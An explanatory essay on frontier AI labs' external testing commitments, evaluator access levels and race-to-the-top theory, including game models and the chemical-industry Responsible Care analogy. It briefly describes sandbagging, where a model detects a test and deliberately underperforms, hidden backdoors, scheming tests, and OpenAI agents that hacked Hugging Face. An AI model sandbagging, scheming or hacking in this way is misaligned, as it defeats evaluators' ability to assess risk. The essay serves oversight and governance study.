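# Do frontier AI labs' external testing commitments push rivals to match them?

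## What labs commit to when they promise external testing

In external testing, people who do not work for an AI developer examine its models or the safeguards and practices around them. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, already look for dangers in their own products, but outsiders can check that work in depth only if the lab gives them access. Several labs have publicly promised to do so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long argued that when one lab commits to a safety practice, its rivals come under pressure to match it.

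The most direct test of that claim began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that independent evaluators would work inside the company permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Amodei called on every frontier lab to do the same, but Anthropic's promise did not depend on their agreeing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day. In a post that appears in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and wrote, "we will do the same."

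Altman appears to have followed Amodei within hours, but both companies may have been reacting to the same events. Altman also wrote that slowing the pace of AI development had occupied OpenAI for weeks, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI. It is also unclear how much "the same" covers. Amodei promised each evaluator a desk, a badge and a company computer, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Altman's short post did not specify how long the evaluators would stay, who would choose them or what they could publish.

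### The promise and the practice

A testing commitment is a lab's public promise to allow external testing. The promise and the testing can each exist without the other. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, lists several 2025 tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with "no company involvement". METR needed no promise from DeepSeek because the company had released the models for anyone to download. In OpenAI's case, the promise came first. It announced its first agreements with embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a lab, with access to internal systems and staff) on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's post. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised.

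Labs make these promises in executives' posts, in joint texts such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, or in their own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It typically lists capability levels that would call for stronger protection and describes how the lab will secure the model and limit its use. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

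Labs usually report external testing in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, but these cards are often a poor record of what outsiders did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025 and found cards that mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, omitted their methods, or did not name them. Readers who want to check whether a lab kept its promise therefore often have to rely on what the evaluators themselves disclose.

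### The labs, the evaluators and the institutes

The most important promises here come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also have policies on the risks of their most advanced models.

A few small organisations do much of the outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures models' ability to carry out long tasks on their own and to speed up AI research. Its list of evaluations goes back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Apollo Research tests models for what researchers call scheming, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, including virology. Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates model behaviour such as deception. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind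 AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also examine models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed in time. Labs take part by choice. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law requires outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers.

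### Before release, after it, or throughout

External testing commitments can differ in timing. A lab that admits outside evaluators only after release gives them the same access as any customer, with a model that refuses dangerous requests and a limit on how many questions they can send. The refusals can hide what the model is able to do, and if the evaluators find a danger, the public already has access to the model.

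Testing before release gives the lab a chance to act on the findings, but the lab may keep changing the model, so the tested version may differ slightly from the released one. Testing at this stage also misses some of the risk. Labs use powerful models internally before anyone outside sees them, and sometimes never release them. They also keep altering models after launch, often without asking the evaluators back, which is why Brundage and colleagues describe most assessments as one-off snapshots. An embedded evaluator can in principle follow a model through training, internal use and release.

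### Three levels of access

External testing commitments vary most in how much access they give evaluators. An evaluator may only be able to send questions to a finished model and read the answers, or may also have access to training data, internal systems and staff. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap, each including everything in the previous one.

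| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the lab discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it before release, including versions without safety training; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, a list of safeguards, short statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain it on data of her own; see how probable each possible output was; see how the safety filters respond | Detailed test methods, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
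| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and change its internal states; retrain it towards any goal; examine the filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would explain a dangerous step in growing a virus. With AL1 access, she can repeatedly question a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, varying the wording. If the model gives the dangerous answer once in a thousand tries on average, she has about a 37% chance of never seeing it in a thousand tries. With AL2 access, she can look up the probability of a particular answer even if the model never produces it. She can also retrain the model on biology texts to get a firmer upper limit on its abilities. AL3 access helps with the harder problem of sandbagging, where a model detects a test and underperforms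 on purpose. Its answers would look like those of a model that lacks the ability, but its internal states may show that it is underperforming deliberately.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 in 2025 is a rough example of AL1. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, along with selected internal results, and several of the groups could read the model's reasoning. For AL2, Charnock and colleagues cite UK AISI and CAISI's work on safety filters. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of the filters, the scores the filters produced and details of their design.

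When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, there were no examples of AL3 among closed commercial models. In November, OpenAI agreed to something similar to AL3, letting researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, analyse its models during training runs. How far this counts as external testing is debatable, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

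Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for testing what a model can do, but embedded evaluators also examine what the company does. Amodei wants them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab follows its stated practices (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). To do that, they need to talk with staff and see incidents as they happen. A lab could grant full AL3 access to a model without allowing either.

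### Time allowed

Under the EU code, most evaluations need at least 20 business days. Labs have often allowed far less. Apollo Research and UK AISI had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, cut back its plans to fit, and then received four. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November are longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one lasting four months.

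Evaluators given three weeks or less mostly run the tests they already have. They can find obvious problems, but they usually cannot build a test for the particular model or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. If they find no problems, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

More time only partly makes up for shallow access, and deeper access only partly makes up for a lack of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with little time gets further with AL2 tools because she needs fewer samples. But a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) is very hard to find from the outside, even for someone who has the whole training dataset, and a team with only a few days can make little use of a large set of internal reports. A generous offer on one dimension can therefore be worth very little if the lab is restrictive on another.

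### Who sets the questions, who pays and who publishes

Even with good access and enough time, an outside evaluator may not get to choose the question. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work. In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusion about the model. In a methodology review, outsiders comment on tests that OpenAI has designed and run. OpenAI used this for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, because few organisations outside the big labs could have repeated the experiments. In expert probing, specialists try the model on their own scenarios and fill in a survey, which OpenAI uses in its assessment. All three can reasonably be called external testing, but only the independent evaluation leaves both the method and the conclusion to the outsiders.

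OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and states that payment never depends on the result. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and free model use from the labs, so it is not fully independent. It has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, NPR reported. Anthropic will pay for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while the nonprofits it is discussing pilots with would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

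The last dimension is the publication right, an evaluator's freedom to publish findings without the lab's approval. Extracts from OpenAI's contracts, which it published in November 2025, show that its assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said this was to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, and it named reports by METR and Apollo Research that came out after its review. Amodei's promise of September 2026 is at the other end of the range, since it let Anthropic remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. However, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that by October Anthropic was sorting its evaluators into three tiers, according to their access and whether they needed its permission to publish. This matters to people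 outside the lab because an evaluator who needs permission may be silent only because the lab refused it.

### Three views of why labs promise

There are three main views of what happens when a lab promises external testing. Anthropic holds that a lab that visibly adopts a safety practice gives its rivals reasons to match or exceed it, which starts a "race to the top". Sceptics expect rivals to free-ride on the good reputation that another lab's caution earns for the industry, either by doing nothing or by using the same name for a practice that gives testers less access, less time or less freedom to publish. Others think external testing spread because government officials convened the labs, drafted the promises and offered institutes to do the testing.

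## Anthropic's case that one lab's commitments pull rivals up

AI companies compete for researchers, customers and good publicity. Anthropic's theory is that a lab can use this competition to spread safety practices, because once the lab is known for a practice, rivals without it risk losing people and business. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives the fullest account. Amodei describes the race to the top as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and relying on market-like pressures to bring the rest of the industry along, rather than rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

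Amodei's main example is hiring. He wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few people have told them, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compared this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate choices.

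Amodei also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and he expects the public to oversee the industry better when it can read detailed analyses of the risks. If he is right, Anthropic can make other companies' models safer as well as its own. This is a large part of his reason for building frontier models, since he argues that the total risk from AI would be higher if Anthropic did not exist.

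The hiring story is first-hand but weak evidence. Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He also prompts the candidates himself, so the pressure on rivals does not come from the market alone. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that someone who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices whether or not they decided her choice. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

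### How the theory developed

Anthropic planned for external testing before it had a theory of how rivals would respond. Its essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) mainly argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. One sentence near the middle said that Anthropic planned, in the near future, to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The essay does not use the phrase "race to the top". In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak complained that it did not discuss how the company's actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work.

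The first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) followed in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if a model passed a given capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a race to the top as one of the policy's original aims. It had hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. It also wanted to push its own staff to treat safeguards as launch requirements, and to build agreement among companies and governments about when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic wrote this account after it knew which of its hopes had come true.

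Amodei's later writing gave more weight to law. In a 2025 New York Times opinion piece, he noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies similar to Anthropic's. But he argued that legislation might be needed to keep companies disclosing, because their incentives could change as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he called for transparency laws that would require every frontier company to follow such practices.

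In September, Amodei (2026) returned to voluntary action in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described Anthropic's aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and made embedded evaluators the next practice to compete on. He also called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match Anthropic's pledge, so he did not rely on competition alone.

### The steps of the argument

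Together, these texts contain a five-step argument. Anthropic states some steps outright and leaves parts of the others implied. Much of the argument concerns safety frameworks and safeguards, and only some concerns external testing.

| Step | What Anthropic or Amodei has claimed | Does the claim cover external testing? |
|---|---|---|
| A lab adopts a practice | Anthropic published its first RSP partly so that others would follow | Yes: the 2023 plan for an outside evaluator and the 2026 pledge to embed evaluators |
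| Its example shows that the practice is affordable | Examples show that responsible practices are "possible"; one set of safeguards came at "reasonable costs" | No: the cost claim is about safeguards |
| Staff, customers, journalists and officials ask rivals why they lack it | Recruits do so, and sometimes customers and media; the role of officials is an inference | Not specifically: "practice X" could be anything |
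| Rivals match it | The RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks | No: the examples are frameworks and safeguards |
| The practice becomes a standard, then law | Anthropic hoped for both, and points to laws in California, New York and the EU | Yes, from June 2026, as a proposal for new law |

The step about cost is weaker than it looks. A practice that is manageable for the leading lab may not be for a rival that is short of money or behind in the race. Unlike safeguards, external testing also risks exposing trade secrets to outsiders with deep access. A company's success in running a good filter against bioweapons questions therefore doesn't show that it could comfortably let outsiders watch it train a model.

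Amodei wrote in November that a leading company can pull its rivals up with more force, but he acknowledged that by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practices seem badly inadequate to him. He also points out that Amodei admits a company in second place can still exert some pull, which weakens the case for being first. Amodei thinks the pull from second place is weaker, but he gives no evidence of how much.

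Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom. But he observes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei's sincerity would not settle that question, because a theory in which the market leader does the most good by staying in the lead is very convenient for the market leader.

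### What Anthropic thinks worked

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026, it assessed the original theory. It judged that the policy had made the company build stronger safeguards, mainly classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. By May 2025 it had put in place all the protections it calls ASL-3, which are aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might seek help with chemical or biological weapons.

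Anthropic also claimed to have influenced rivals. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies built bioweapons classifiers like its own. Governments in California, New York and the EU then began to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic called "exactly what our RSP had set out to do." Its evidence that it caused any of this is mostly that its policy came first. It did not list external testing among the practices it said its example had spread.

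Anthropic was more open about what had failed. It had expected that evidence of a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Outside testers would run into the same problem because it came from the tests themselves.

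Government was the other disappointment. Anthropic found that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the RSP no longer includes Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That promise implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not build the safeguards in time, whatever its rivals were doing.

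Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a mostly clarifying update from April, argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. In the February announcement, it cited a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that the highest security standard for protecting a model from theft was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

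The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. This considerably narrows what Anthropic expects from a race to the top. It still expects a good example to spread practices that a single lab can adopt alone, but for the most demanding ones it now wants rivals or governments to act at the same time.

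An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

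In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the clause on copying better safeguards as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to adopt it. The clause applies the theory to Anthropic itself, which promises to copy rivals' better safeguards. But the cost condition means that Anthropic would not have to copy a safeguard that was much more expensive for it than for the rival.

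Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In a post that appears in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that he hoped such steps would be "useful to others". Rivals can follow this example, but they can no longer count on Anthropic to slow down next time.

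### When the new policy requires external review

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the overall risk from its models. It must have a report reviewed externally only if two conditions are both met:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model. In version 3.1, this means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, to about double the expected rate, that is probably due to automated research.
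- The public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. Anthropic's own leadership, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) makes this decision.

The terms of the review are fairly generous. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's conduct.

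However, the clause guarantees only that reviewers can read and criticise a document, not that they can test the model, which Anthropic had planned to allow in March 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic said that none of its current models required a review, although it was already running pilots. Its practice therefore went further than its promise, and a rival could have matched the promise by doing very little.

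Williams and Freund object that Anthropic will in the meantime be "grading its own homework". Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them, which would show potential reviewers that there is demand.

### Does a withdrawn promise license others to withdraw theirs?

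Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic, many of them modelled on the RSP. They worry that some will use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing, without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. He defends the change by saying that he always saw such commitments as a route to regulation, and that the political will for regulation has fallen well short of his hopes. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

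The promise was also less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund recount that the first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic still gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it, so some people have lost trust in its commitments.

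Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They would rather have Anthropic admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would not honour. But they think that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment will not get the reaction a pause would have.

Karnofsky explains why Anthropic might be right to withdraw the promise, but he does not show that rivals will be unaffected. If rivals copy the leader because recruits and journalists compare them with it, they can also follow it when it weakens a commitment. A lab under pressure to promise a pause can now answer that Anthropic doesn't promise one either.

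### From example to law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for compulsory external testing. He explained that Anthropic had previously backed transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He now thought the risks were clear enough, chiefly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

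He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency, like the US aviation regulator, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

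Law that compels the laggards is better understood as the intended last step of the race to the top than as an admission that leading by example failed. Anthropic's account of its 2023 aims already included informing law, and Amodei argued in 2025 that voluntary disclosure might not last. The Indian Express reported that in September 2026 he still wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislation caught up.

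Anthropic's June proposal goes further than writing an existing practice into law, though, because it would give the government a veto over deploying a model. Under Anthropic's own policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make that decision, and no outside tester can stop them.

The order of events in June also complicates Amodei's claim that Anthropic's peers were coming round to positions it had advocated for years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI eight days before Anthropic published its framework. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic's earlier advocacy, but it cannot have been copying the framework. The institute also found that OpenAI gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the institutions that would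 assess models.

By 30 November, eleven weeks after Anthropic had volunteered to admit embedded evaluators, Amodei wanted the law to require them too. If Congress agreed, Anthropic could credit its own example for the result, while those who credit governments could attribute it to compulsion. Rivals' behaviour before any such law is therefore a better test of whether Anthropic's example influences them on its own.

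## The case that rivals free-ride or match only in name

Sceptics of the race to the top expect some rivals to free-ride, because a lab that turns testers away can release its models sooner. They expect others to copy the practice in name but not in substance. Managers at either kind of lab may sincerely want safer AI and still believe that a less careful company will get ahead if they stop to test properly.

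### Why a race wears down caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams skimp on safety even though a disaster would leave them all with nothing. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival winning.

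In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, and all n teams settle on the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

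With two teams, and with μ and e (how much each team minds losing) both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and they mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much labs mind losing to each other, which is very hard to measure.

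In this model, disaster is more likely when all teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, so it takes large risks when it is barely ahead. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. That is a problem for external testing, because rivals can learn from published results how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, though, that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

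The model does not include outside testers, but testing would count towards a team's safety level because it takes time the team could spend getting ahead. The model also leaves out recruits, customers and journalists, whose pressure is the basis of Anthropic's theory. It shows what could happen without that pressure, but not whether the pressure is strong enough to change that outcome.

### Five conditions for cooperation

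Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the usual incentives for companies to be careful are weak in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators struggle to understand the technology. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but regulation and lawsuits make it expensive for them to skimp on safety.

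In their analysis, a lab "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable investment in safety and "defects" if it does not. Labs can cooperate in this sense and still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each lab is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** labs gain a lot if they all cooperate.
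- **Low exposure:** a lab loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a lab gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** labs do badly if they all defect.

Anthropic's theory relies mostly on low advantage, meaning that a lab gains little by refusing outside testing. It gains less if recruits and customers turn away from labs that refuse.

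Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they admit this may be false. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. If that is true of AI, a few weeks' delay for testing does a lab little harm, and the sceptics' argument is much weaker.

### A worked example

In a simple example with illustrative numbers, two labs must each decide whether to let outsiders test their next model. If neither tests, each gets 0. Testing subtracts 3 for staff time and delay. If both test, each gains 4 in public trust, for a net of 1. If only one tests, it loses 3 on testing, gains no lasting trust and loses 2 in business to its faster rival, for a net of −5. The rival gains 2, minus a penalty p for being visibly behind on testing, which might come from recruits, customers or published scorecards.

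| | Lab B tests | Lab B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −5, B gets 2 − p |
| **Lab A does not test** | A gets 2 − p, B gets −5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If p is below 1, each lab does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If the other lab tests, refusing brings more than the 1 that testing would bring, and if the other lab refuses, it brings 0 rather than −5. Both labs therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 1 if both tested, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

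Once p reaches 1, a lab no longer gains by refusing to test while its rival tests. It is indifferent at exactly 1 and prefers to test above 1. A lab that visibly tests first can then expect its rival to follow. This two-lab race to the top works even if neither lab cares about safety.

The lab that goes first still has to judge p, the chance that its rival follows, correctly. It gets 1 if its rival follows, −5 if its rival doesn't, and 0 if it never moves, so going first is worthwhile only if it thinks p is above five in six. If it lost only 1 by testing alone, p would only have to be above one in two. The risk of acting alone therefore matters a great deal for commitments where the loss would be large, and Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion when it stopped promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

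### Why a cheap copy can beat both refusing and testing

Now suppose the second lab can test shallowly at a cost of 0.5. It might give a friendly contractor a few days with a finished model and call this external testing. If observers cannot tell the difference, the lab earns the same 4 in trust and nets 3.5, compared with 1 for testing properly.

The shallow version also beats refusing, which brings at most 2. In this example, the second lab would never free-ride openly, even without a penalty, and a higher p would not make its testing deeper. Public pressure on labs that refuse all testing could produce more announcements of testing without more scrutiny.

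Full testing becomes worthwhile for the lab only if the expected penalty for shallow testing (the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection) is at least 2.5. The penalty therefore has to be at least 10 if observers catch one shallow programme in four, and at least 25 if they catch one in ten. Everyone can see an open refusal, so deterring it takes a penalty of only 1.

The lab that moved first has the same incentive to switch to shallow testing. If both labs did so, each would net 3.5, and the public would trust two companies that nobody had properly examined.

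The example omits an important benefit by assuming that a lab gains only trust from testing. A lab that expects testers to find expensive flaws before its customers do has a reason to test thoroughly even if testing earns it no trust.

A lab can also match in name only without meaning to deceive anyone. Askell and colleagues accept that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. External testing has this problem, since even the EU code doesn't define "appropriate" access. As a remedy, Askell and colleagues propose more openness, including letting outside visitors into labs, so that companies can show one another that they follow the same norms. But external testing is itself a form of that openness, so if it becomes shallow, labs lose one of their best ways of checking on each other.

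### How Responsible Care worked

The chemical industry tried something similar in October 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care after public opinion had turned against the industry. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and other chemical companies' reputations suffered too. According to Nash, who surveyed the codes of US trade associations, such codes appeared in industries the public considered unsafe or unable to control themselves.

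Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or, in theory, by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, with no requirement for outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

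King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used a government database to which US factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product, to see whether members became cleaner faster than similar companies outside the programme.

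Large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose, were more likely to join, but so were companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, since after an accident a member could claim that it had followed accepted practice. They describe the danger as a "smoke screen", because a shared standard makes careful and careless companies look alike.

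In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help members cut emissions.

Their results for the industry as a whole are more encouraging for Anthropic. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest this may be because Responsible Care drew attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, a penalty for visibly lagging pushed non-members to improve, while members could relax. This is close to what the worked example predicts, except that non-members cut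 their emissions instead of joining in name.

Members in the study may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The statistical models account for only a small part of why some companies improved more than others, and the study covers only emissions, not the other things the codes dealt with.

Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, however. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that taking part in the programme cut accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was less than a quarter as large. For the higher estimate, they assumed that regulatory pressure over pollution affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. That may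 be wrong if the same pressure made managers more careful in general.

Even the lower estimate suggests that a programme without sanctions can change behaviour. The difference is probably because an explosion damages a company's own plant, whereas its neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. By the same reasoning, labs would probably be keener on tests that find flaws likely to hurt their own business than on tests for dangers to everyone else.

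### What outside audits changed

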